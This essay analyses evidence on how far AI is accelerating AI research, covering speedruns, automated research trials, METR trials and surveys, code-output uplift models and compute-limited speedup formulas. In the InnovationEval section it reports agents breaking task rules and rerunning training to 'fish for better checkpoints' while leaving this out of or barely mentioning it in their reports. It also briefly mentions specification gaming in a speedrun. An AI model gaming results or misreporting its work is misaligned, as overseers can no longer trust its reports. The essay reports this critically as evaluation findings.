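Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, while switching recipes was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7.

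Making both changes together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, which is less than the 44x product of the two separate gains. The Transformer components also gave a smaller gain together than the product of their separate gains. A forecaster who multiplies separately measured improvements will therefore probably overestimate the total.

Scale limits this experiment too. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity, so poor text harms them more. A large model may do better with more text, even if the text is of lower average quality. Many changes to the recipe matter mainly because they keep large runs stable or affordable, and an experiment on small models hardly measures these benefits. The ratio of 12.0x to 3.7x may therefore be quite different at the frontier. The experiment also covers only pretraining, the main phase in which a model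 learns to predict text, and much recent progress has come from later phases.

Speed tests miss most of this progress. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, keeps the training text fixed, so an agent gets no credit for finding better text and could excel while being poor at improving data. Data work may still suit automation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Patel and Han that automated researchers could test many data improvements directly by training models on different collections of text and comparing the results. Epoch AI adds that growth in training compute may limit progress from data less than it limits progress from methods that depend on scale. However, filtering can improve a fixed stock of web text only so much, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can extend that stock.

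### From a small program to a frontier run

The NanoGPT speedrun is better evidence about frontier training than a single kernel is, because contestants set its records by changing almost every part of the process, including the optimiser, model design, numerical precision and code. This might suggest that frontier training could also become 15x faster, or perhaps even 100x, since some tricks work only at large scale.

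The main objection is that the original program probably had far more room for improvement than frontier code, because it was only about 300 lines long and its author wrote it to be easy to read, not fast. Frontier developers' spending also suggests that large gains are hard to find. Efficiency has grown something like 3x a year, while compute has grown about 5x and research labour about 3x. If frontier methods still had many easy improvements left, much smaller increases in compute and labour should have been enough to produce that efficiency growth. Very large gains remain possible, but they would probably require far more research than people have done so far.

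As a rough example of these adjustments, suppose a model makes a small training program 50x as fast, 25x from better use of the hardware and 2x from a better training method. A frontier developer already uses 40% of its chips' peak speed, and the model's ideas raise this to 50%, so the hardware gain shrinks to 1.25x. The developer also already knows half of the method improvements, measured in doublings, which leaves a method gain of 1.4x. If half of the remaining doublings survive at large scale, the method gain falls to 1.2x.

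The two parts together give the developer a gain of about 1.5x, assuming that they multiply fully. At a normal pace of 3x a year, this is worth a little over four months of progress. The percentages are guesses, and published measurements from developers would be better where they exist. The calculation covers only one round of improvements, and further rounds depend on whether AI can keep coming up with new ideas.

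### Finding something worth trying

In a speed test, a program can score every attempt within minutes, and a failed idea wastes little time. An agent can do well by making many small changes and keeping those that help. Researchers must also choose a problem, decide which results to believe and recognise when to give up on an approach.

Even within speed tests, only some gains involve new ideas. In one contest, the goal is to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their speedup by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Such changes are shallow under METR's classification of speedrun improvements. Fable added new ideas to a stronger starting solution. A score alone would not show this difference, so a forecaster needs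 to look at what the model changed.

AI agents have done very well on some research problems with a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's score alone and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000.

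People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed all the experiments. The setting suited the agents because they could learn quickly from their mistakes. The models had only about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Anthropic chose them partly so that each training run would take less than two hours. The result did not transfer cleanly to the large models in Anthropic's products. The agents had produced a real research result, but its value at the frontier was less certain than a reader might conclude from the 97% alone.

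In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a broader success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Here too, people had already identified the failures and worked out how to measure them, so the study did not test whether agents can identify problems themselves. It is good evidence that they can find solutions once a problem is well defined.

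InnovationEval, which Owen describes, also had a clear score, but the agents did much worse. Epoch AI chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a technique that would improve on a strong existing method. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

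Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. After comparing scores at similar training times and removing the part that broke the task's rules, Epoch AI credited Sol with 15% of SDPO's gain. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's text in a separate test, but all three fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So the agents had trouble making a difficult method work, as well as thinking of one.

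Both original agents also exaggerated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's did not mention them at all. If people have to check every result this carefully, they lose some of the time the agents save.

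People inside AI companies can overestimate AI's contribution too. According to Section 2 of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, early claims of large research gains from AI did not hold up when the company investigated them. The summary does not describe the claims, so we can't tell how large the errors were. Still, a forecaster should give little weight to a reported AI discovery until someone has compared it with existing methods and repeated the result.

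Another test used no automatic score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, and presents two case studies of broader research. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report, describes the method. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other about detecting faults in a type of neural network. A system built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to research each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper on that question then marked the system's version.

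The authors who marked the system's two papers gave them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the existing research competently and did not cheat. But it committed to a hypothesis too early, did not backtrack when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing credit unused. One outside expert suggested that a different scaffold might fix some of these faults, and Kapoor's team is still improving the one it used. Two papers are too few for a reliable estimate, and the markers may have preferred their own approach to the question.

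### Testing judgement separately

Some tests try to measure research judgement without asking a model to complete a whole project. Anthropic searched records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

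Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researchers had made a poor choice, so the 64% does not show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. The change between models is more informative, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The judge may also have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

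Judging whole proposals seems to be harder. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is not far outside what luck could produce. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. Models had become much better at speed tests by then, so progress on those tests evidently does not guarantee progress in judging research.

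The two judgement tests measure different skills. In Anthropic's test, the model sees a detailed record of an investigation and must suggest one useful step, such as checking a setting before running more experiments. In TASTE, the model must compare whole projects. A model could be good at the first and bad at the second, as a junior researcher might be.

The full research tasks also differ in how much they reward trial and error. Anthropic's agents worked on a problem where two people had closed only 23% of the gap, and they could run a new experiment every couple of hours. InnovationEval required something new that would beat an already strong method, and small adjustments were unlikely to do that. An earlier test by METR and Epoch AI falls in between. In that test, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result, compared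 with two for Claude Opus 4.6, but it judged ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers had little time, and the model might have done better with more time.

Some of the remaining difference comes from which human work the AI is compared with. InnovationEval compares agents with a technique that worked well enough to publish, and most ideas that human researchers try never get that far. An average research team given the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed to match SDPO. Anthropic's next-step test favours the models because it compares them with people at moments when those people had gone wrong. To measure how close AI is to ordinary researchers, an evaluator would need to give both the same unsolved problem, compute and deadline, and count the failures on each side.

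## Converting faster coding into researcher output

Much of researchers' work is writing code, so AI can raise their output long before it can do whole research projects. How much output rises depends on the rest of the job and on what researchers do with the hours they save.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a simple estimate. Suppose coding takes a fraction β of a researcher's time and AI makes it g times as fast. The work that used to fill a week then takes 1 − β + β/g weeks, so output rises by this factor:

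1 / (1 − β + β/g)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 8x as fast, output rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or 1.78x. Infinitely fast coding would double output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. This limit falls to 1.43x if coding takes 30% of the time and rises to 3.3x if it takes 70%.

The law assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, but more code can create more of the other work. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code. An engineer who used to spend 5% of the week reviewing code would need 40% of it to review eight times as much at the same pace. The company now has Claude check every proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's chat website.

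Researchers can also change how they work when code takes less time to write. Instead of thinking for a day about which of twenty settings to test, a researcher can have an agent write all twenty experiments, if there is enough compute to run them. This gets more research out of the same amount of thinking, so output can rise above Amdahl's limit.

### Two production functions

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. Here the output is research, and the inputs are code and everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. The formulas use these symbols:

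- Y is research output.
- c is the amount of code and n is the amount of other work. Both start at 1, their level before AI.
- β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other.

The most common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = c^β × n^(1 − β)

If β is one half and the other work stays the same, research output has no ceiling, but each doubling requires four times as much code.

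The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows other values of σ:

Y = [β c^ρ + (1 − β) n^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If the time needed to write a given amount of code falls by 1% relative to other work, a researcher who divides the week sensibly raises the ratio of code to other work by about σ per cent. When σ is 0, research needs code and other work in a fixed ratio, and the result is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, code can largely replace other work.

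### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8x as much code per day as they had before coding agents. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated the researcher uplift this implies, assuming that coding took half of researchers' time and that AI helps with nothing else. Kwa asked people what share of time was reasonable, and half was roughly the median answer. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

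This is above Amdahl's limit of 2x, but that limit does not apply if the extra code is as useful as the old. The limit assumes a fixed mix of tasks, in which case code output can rise no faster than research output and so could not have more than doubled. Code output rose eightfold, so researchers now use much more code for each piece of research.

The CES calculation takes another step, because Anthropic reported how much code people produce, not how much faster they produce it. Let M be the growth in code output, which is 8 here, and let U be the researcher uplift. If researchers divide their time to get the most research done, then:

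U = [β g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

For any σ other than 1, a forecaster can find the coding speedup g that makes M equal 8, then calculate the uplift U. If σ is 0.5, g must be 23x because researchers now spend only 17% of their time on coding, and U is 2.75x. If σ is 2, g need only be 4.8x because they now spend 83% of their time on coding, and U is 2.91x. In both cases, multiplying g by the proportional change in coding time gives about 8.

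The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little reason to write eight times as much unless coding has become extremely fast, and such a large speedup frees a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they move most of their time into coding, so a modest speedup is enough. Kwa gives an approximation for values of σ near 1:

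change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's 8x is close to that, so raising σ by one unit adds only about 0.02 to ln U, which increases the uplift by about 2%.

The share of time spent on coding, β, affects the estimate much more than σ does. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 2.83x when β is 0.5, but 1.87x when it is 0.3 and 4.3x when it is 0.7. Kwa keeps β at 0.5 but says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. A survey of how Anthropic's researchers spent their time in 2024 would therefore narrow the estimate more than a better value for σ would.

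### When more code is worth less

The 2.83x estimate also assumes that every new line of code is as useful as an old one. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, such as a quick plot, and less with code that could ruin an expensive training run. Kwa's fuller model separates these two kinds of code and combines them using a CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, since neither easily replaces the other. It then combines code with other work using a Cobb-Douglas function. In this model, high-stakes coding gets a third as many doublings of speed as low-stakes coding, so if AI makes low-stakes coding 27x as fast, it makes high-stakes coding only 3x as fast.

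The model gives an uplift of 2.33x if low-stakes code used to take 90% of coding time, and 2.66x if it took 30%. At these shares, eight times as much code is worth only 5.4 to 7.1 times as much. Kwa considers shares outside 30% to 90% implausible. A share below 30%, for instance, would mean AI speeds up writing low-stakes code more than 45x.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added an estimated 1.83x as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22x to 2.57x). Dividing the 8x rise in output at Anthropic by 1.83 leaves 4.4x as much real code, and the fuller model then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of two. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5x its old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it has since reached 8x even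 though the newer models do not seem much wordier.

Some of the extra code does something new but barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Useful additions can also distort the count. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic describes this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

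Such code still has some value if researchers choose their tasks sensibly, because someone who spends an hour with AI on a task that would take 25 hours by hand must expect the result to be worth at least that hour. But Kwa points out that writing code with AI can be more fun than coding used to be, and that researchers may do more of it than their projects need.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks these problems could defeat the argument. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5x as wordy and that about half of what remains might have very little value. In that case, 8x as much code would amount to about 2.7x as much useful code, and the uplift would be 1.6x, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5x. The two differ mainly over how much of the code is useful. Anthropic could investigate this by having engineers grade a random sample of changes from 2024 and 2026 without knowing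 which year each came from.

Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3x as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x.

### From 8x to 45x

Anthropic has since published a much higher figure in its amended share prospectus: its average engineer contributed over 45x as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024 (described in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). With 45x as the input, Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of 45^0.5, or 6.7x.

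This estimate is much less secure, because 45 is a long way from e². Near σ = 1, ln U now rises by about 0.86 per unit of σ, compared with 0.02 before, so changing σ by 0.1 moves the uplift by about 9%. The table gives exact solutions of the CES formulas, assuming coding took up half of working time before AI.

| σ | Coding speedup for 8x code | Time now spent coding | Uplift | Coding speedup for 45x code | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
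|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 550x | 4% | 3.7x |
| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.80x | 116x | 19% | 4.9x |
| 1.0 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 45x | 50% | 6.7x |
| 1.5 | 5.7x | 70% | 2.86x | 27x | 84% | 9.6x |
| 2.0 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 23x | 96% | 12.2x |

Code volume alone is no longer enough to determine the answer, but measuring the share of time engineers spend on code could narrow it. In the columns for working time, the model gives 6.7x if Anthropic's engineers still spend half their time on code and about 5x if they now spend a fifth. The company would have to decide what counts as coding, since an engineer may start several agents and work on something else while they run.

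The 8x and 45x figures may also not be comparable. Anthropic's report gives the baseline for the 8x as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, while Kwa uses 2021–2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so choosing 2024 or 2021–2024 makes little difference, but including 2025 would raise the baseline. The 8x also measures merged code per active contributor (anyone who contributed in the previous twelve months), whereas the 45x is per engineer.

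If both figures measured the same thing, output would have grown 5.6x in one quarter, after growing 1.4x in the quarter before. Teams of agents that write code with little supervision could produce such a jump, but so could a change in what Anthropic counts. A forecaster shouldn't fit a growth rate to the two figures without knowing which explains the jump.

People also cannot be reading all of this code as they once did. An engineer who used to spend 5% of their time reviewing code would need more than two weeks' working time every week to review 45 times as much. Kwa warns that code may become more bloated when researchers have no time to read it, so the old correction for wordy code may now be too small.

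Calculating uplift from average code output also overstates the average uplift, because uplift rises more slowly than code output. Suppose nine engineers each produce 5x as much code as before and a tenth, who runs a large team of agents, produces 405x. The average is 45x. With β at one half, the nine each have an uplift of 2.2x and the tenth has 20x, so the average uplift is 4.0x, not the 6.7x calculated from the average output.

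Even so, 45x is hard to explain away. Rush's two corrections would leave 15x as much real code, and an uplift of 3.9x under Cobb-Douglas, or 3.2x to 4.7x for σ between 0.5 and 2. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would fall below 2x only if more than 90% of the new code were worthless. That is possible when code takes almost no effort to produce, but it's a much stronger claim than the one Rush needed for the 8x.

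### Timing developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure the time AI saves without counting lines of code. METR (2026) summarises two such trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Models were far weaker then, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' estimates of their own speedup were off by about 40 percentage points, which still matters because much of the later evidence consists of such estimates.

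METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had been in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which caused problems for METR's study. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it.

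A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, the measured total falls from 80 hours to 72, a saving of 10%.

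The developers who did take part created other problems. Some worked on another task while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. Others' work differed in quality with and without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

METR's later pilot with the fine-tuning script avoids most of these difficulties, because METR chose the task and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot compares one model with another, so it can't measure the total uplift from AI. No trial of this kind shows how people choose their work when AI is always available, and much of the gain or waste may come from those choices.

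### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are inexpensive and can cover all of a person's work, including tasks they would not have attempted without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more AI made their work worth (value). The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the question was worded.

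METR gives an example of how a gain in speed can differ from a gain in value. Someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Doing the same week's work without AI would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the speed gain is 3.9x. If the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth little more than it would have been without AI. The gain in value is closer to researcher uplift, but it is harder for people to judge.

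In two of its questions about value, METR asked respondents how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, an employer would have to hire instead. METR expected higher answers to the second question, because extra copies have to coordinate and so should be less useful than extra speed. The answers were not clearly higher, which suggests that many people gave a general impression instead of working out an answer.

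Other checks also suggest that the answers were too high. METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent estimated in retrospect that the value gain in March 2025 was 1.3x, although METR's first trial measured a slowdown around that time. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

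The sample limits what we can conclude from the survey about AI companies. More than a third of the respondents were academics or doctoral students, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR recommends that AI companies run similar surveys but prioritise managers or productivity researchers over individual contributors. It considers these groups closer to experts on how spending on AI tools affects productivity, so their answers might be more grounded and less biased.

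### The dispute over Anthropic's 4x

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company calls this plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

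In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the true researcher uplift was probably about 1.55x. Greenblatt's main objection is that "productivity uplift" can mean at least four things:

- Serial acceleration is how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. This is closest to researcher uplift.
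- Parallel acceleration is how many times as many people the company would need without AI.
- Current-work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The share of work done by AI might be, for example, the percentage of code that it writes.

Current-work acceleration and serial acceleration can differ greatly for the same week. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours on work that AI does not affect and 20 hours using agents to produce code that would have taken 140 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so current-work acceleration is 4x. But the researcher would never have spent 140 hours on that code. If the week was worth only as much as 60 hours of ordinary work without AI, serial acceleration is 1.5x.

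Anthropic's wording refers to projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of this extra work. It may not exclude all of it, because people can also do many quick extra tasks within a project. METR suspects that staff answering Anthropic's surveys think about the work they do now, which would push their estimates up.

Greenblatt also cites the system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require an uplift roughly ten times what it observed, or about 40x if the observed uplift was 4x. Greenblatt thinks a serial acceleration of about 5x would be enough. The gap may mean that Anthropic uses a very different model of research, or that its 4x does not measure serial acceleration.

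The other reasons for doubt are weaker. Greenblatt believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the uplift closer to 1.5x than 4x, but this was an impression, not a survey result. Anthropic had also said very little at the time about how it ran the poll, though it later published more in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

METR (2026) had similar complaints about the survey of model use in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, concluding that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, its lack of detail and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The March poll was much larger than the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which each had fewer than 20 respondents. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most respondents make.

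In Kwa's model, if coding is half of the job and AI produces 8x as much code, an uplift of 4x requires AI to double the speed of the rest of the work too, because 8^0.5 × 2^0.5 is 4. An uplift of 1.55x, with no help outside coding, requires the amount of useful code to have risen to only about 2.4x, which is close to Rush's guess. The second assumption seems more plausible for early 2026, given how poorly AI agents still judged research ideas. A figure between the two, such as Kwa's 2.5x, requires neither assumption.

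Anthropic also said in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. An uplift of 2.5x is consistent with this, because the pace also depends on compute. The April judgement is now out of date. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for a doubled pace, based on what it expected from future models.

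### Estimating the work behind each change

Besides counting lines of code or asking people, researchers can estimate time savings from records of finished work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and a researcher compared this with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

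Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long one engineer without AI would take to reproduce each of 7,524 changes made between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days that people contributed code, a single person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work, or at least three ordinary working days.

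These estimates correct for wordy code better than a line count does, because they are based on how long a person would need to achieve the same result. They still count the full human time for work that nobody would have done by hand, and they depend on a model's guess about human speed. The METR estimate also covers only tasks on which people used AI. If those tasks take half of someone's time without AI, and AI makes them 13x as fast, Amdahl's law gives a 1.9x speedup for the whole job.

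The evidence for spring 2026 fits a researcher uplift of roughly 1.5x to 3x at Anthropic. The uplift was probably higher by autumn, since the 45x figure is still above 3x after Rush's corrections. No one has published a trial or a careful survey from inside the company for autumn, so the higher estimate depends almost entirely on how much of the new code is useful.

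## Allowing for the compute that experiments need

A researcher who has three times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. The extra ideas have to wait unless the researcher can find tests that use less compute or predict which ideas will fail. Research speedup is therefore usually smaller than researcher uplift.

Experiments already take up most of developers' research and development (R&D) compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Some experiments have to be large because certain ideas show no benefit in a small model. Epoch AI gives the examples of training on people's ratings of a model's answers and training a model to reason before it answers, both of which would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

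### A working formula

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research combines the two inputs in a simple formula:

research speedup = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the researcher uplift, and compute is the developer's experiment compute divided by what it would otherwise have had. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research, while doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46.

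Kwa put the 2.83x uplift estimated from Anthropic's code output into this formula and got a research speedup of 1.77x. A 2x research speedup would need an uplift of about 3.5x.

Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement, and also finds it somewhat plausible that either input has an exponent of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Ho and Whitfill use an exponent of about two-thirds for compute in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) and assume that experiment compute is the only input that matters, partly to keep their model simple.

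| Labour exponent | Compute exponent | Research speedup from 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed for a 2x research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.07x | 2.7x |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.77x | 3.5x |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.41x | 8x |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.37x | 10x |
| 0 | 1 | none | no uplift is enough |

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30x. The formula also gives the pace of progress at one moment, before faster research has used up any easy ideas.

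Experiment compute also grows without AI's help. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or 1.6, each year. If compute grew 8x in two years while uplift reached 3.5x, research would be 5.1x as fast under the formula. But ideas would also be harder to find by then, and much of the past growth in compute only offset that increasing difficulty. To measure how much AI has changed the pace, a forecaster should count only compute beyond its normal growth.

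### Working backwards from the pace of progress

A forecaster can also run the formula in reverse, starting with a measured pace of progress and solving for the uplift that would explain it. After METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, Cotra used this kind of calculation to estimate that doubling the pace of capabilities progress takes a four- to ninefold uplift.

The first step depends on how much of the normal growth in capabilities comes from better methods. Greenblatt guesses about two-thirds, with the rest coming from training compute. If training compute stays on its old trend, methods must advance 2.5x as fast to double the overall growth rate, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If methods account for half of normal growth, they must advance 3x as fast. Cotra gives a wider range of 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

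Squaring that range, which assumes equal exponents of 0.5 for labour and experiment compute, gives the 4x to 9x.

That was the uplift needed when the acceleration began. New ideas get harder to find, and normal growth in staff and compute makes up for this only if progress continues at the old pace, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed is now about 10x, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

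Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x. The agreement is encouraging, but such staff estimates have often been too high.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on each assumption. In the base case, overall progress doubles, methods supply two-thirds of normal growth, both exponents are 0.5, and experiment compute stays on trend. Each row changes one of these assumptions and leaves out any slowdown as easy ideas run out.

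| Change to the base case | Research speedup needed | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| Overall progress is 1.4x as fast | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| Methods supply half of normal growth | 3x | 9x |
| Labour exponent is 0.55 | 2.5x | 5.3x |
| Labour exponent is 0.7 | 2.5x | 3.7x |
| Labour exponent is 0.3 | 2.5x | 21x |
| Experiment compute is twice its trend | 2.5x | 3.1x |

The 1.4x is a real possibility. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to that figure when the analysis includes models from other companies. The last row matters because, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If Anthropic did so, a smaller uplift could explain the same progress.

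Cotra's step from 4x–9x to 10x is the least secure, because using up ideas can add a lot to the necessary uplift. Suppose research input normally has to triple each year to keep progress steady, the growth rate Cunningham and colleagues use. If research goes twice as fast for six months, developers make a year's progress and reach ideas they would normally have reached six months later, with 3^0.5, or 1.7x, as much research input. Labour has to supply all of the extra input, and with an exponent of 0.5 it must grow by the square of 1.7x, or 3x. This raises the necessary uplift from 4x to 12x.

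With a starting research speedup of 3x, the same calculation shows the necessary uplift rising from 9x to 81x in six months. Nobody reports an uplift close to 81x. Either research did not go that fast for that long, or the simple model uses the wrong rate for how quickly ideas get harder.

### How far labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is exactly 1. Research then has no maximum speed, however scarce compute is. If σ is below 1, compute eventually sets a limit. The CES formula with equal weights shows where:

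research speedup = [0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, the speedup cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). For example, if ρ is −0.4, the limit is 2^2.5, or 5.7x.

| σ | ρ | 3x uplift | 10x uplift | 100x uplift | Unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
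| 0.67 | −0.5 | 1.6x | 2.3x | 3.3x | 4x |
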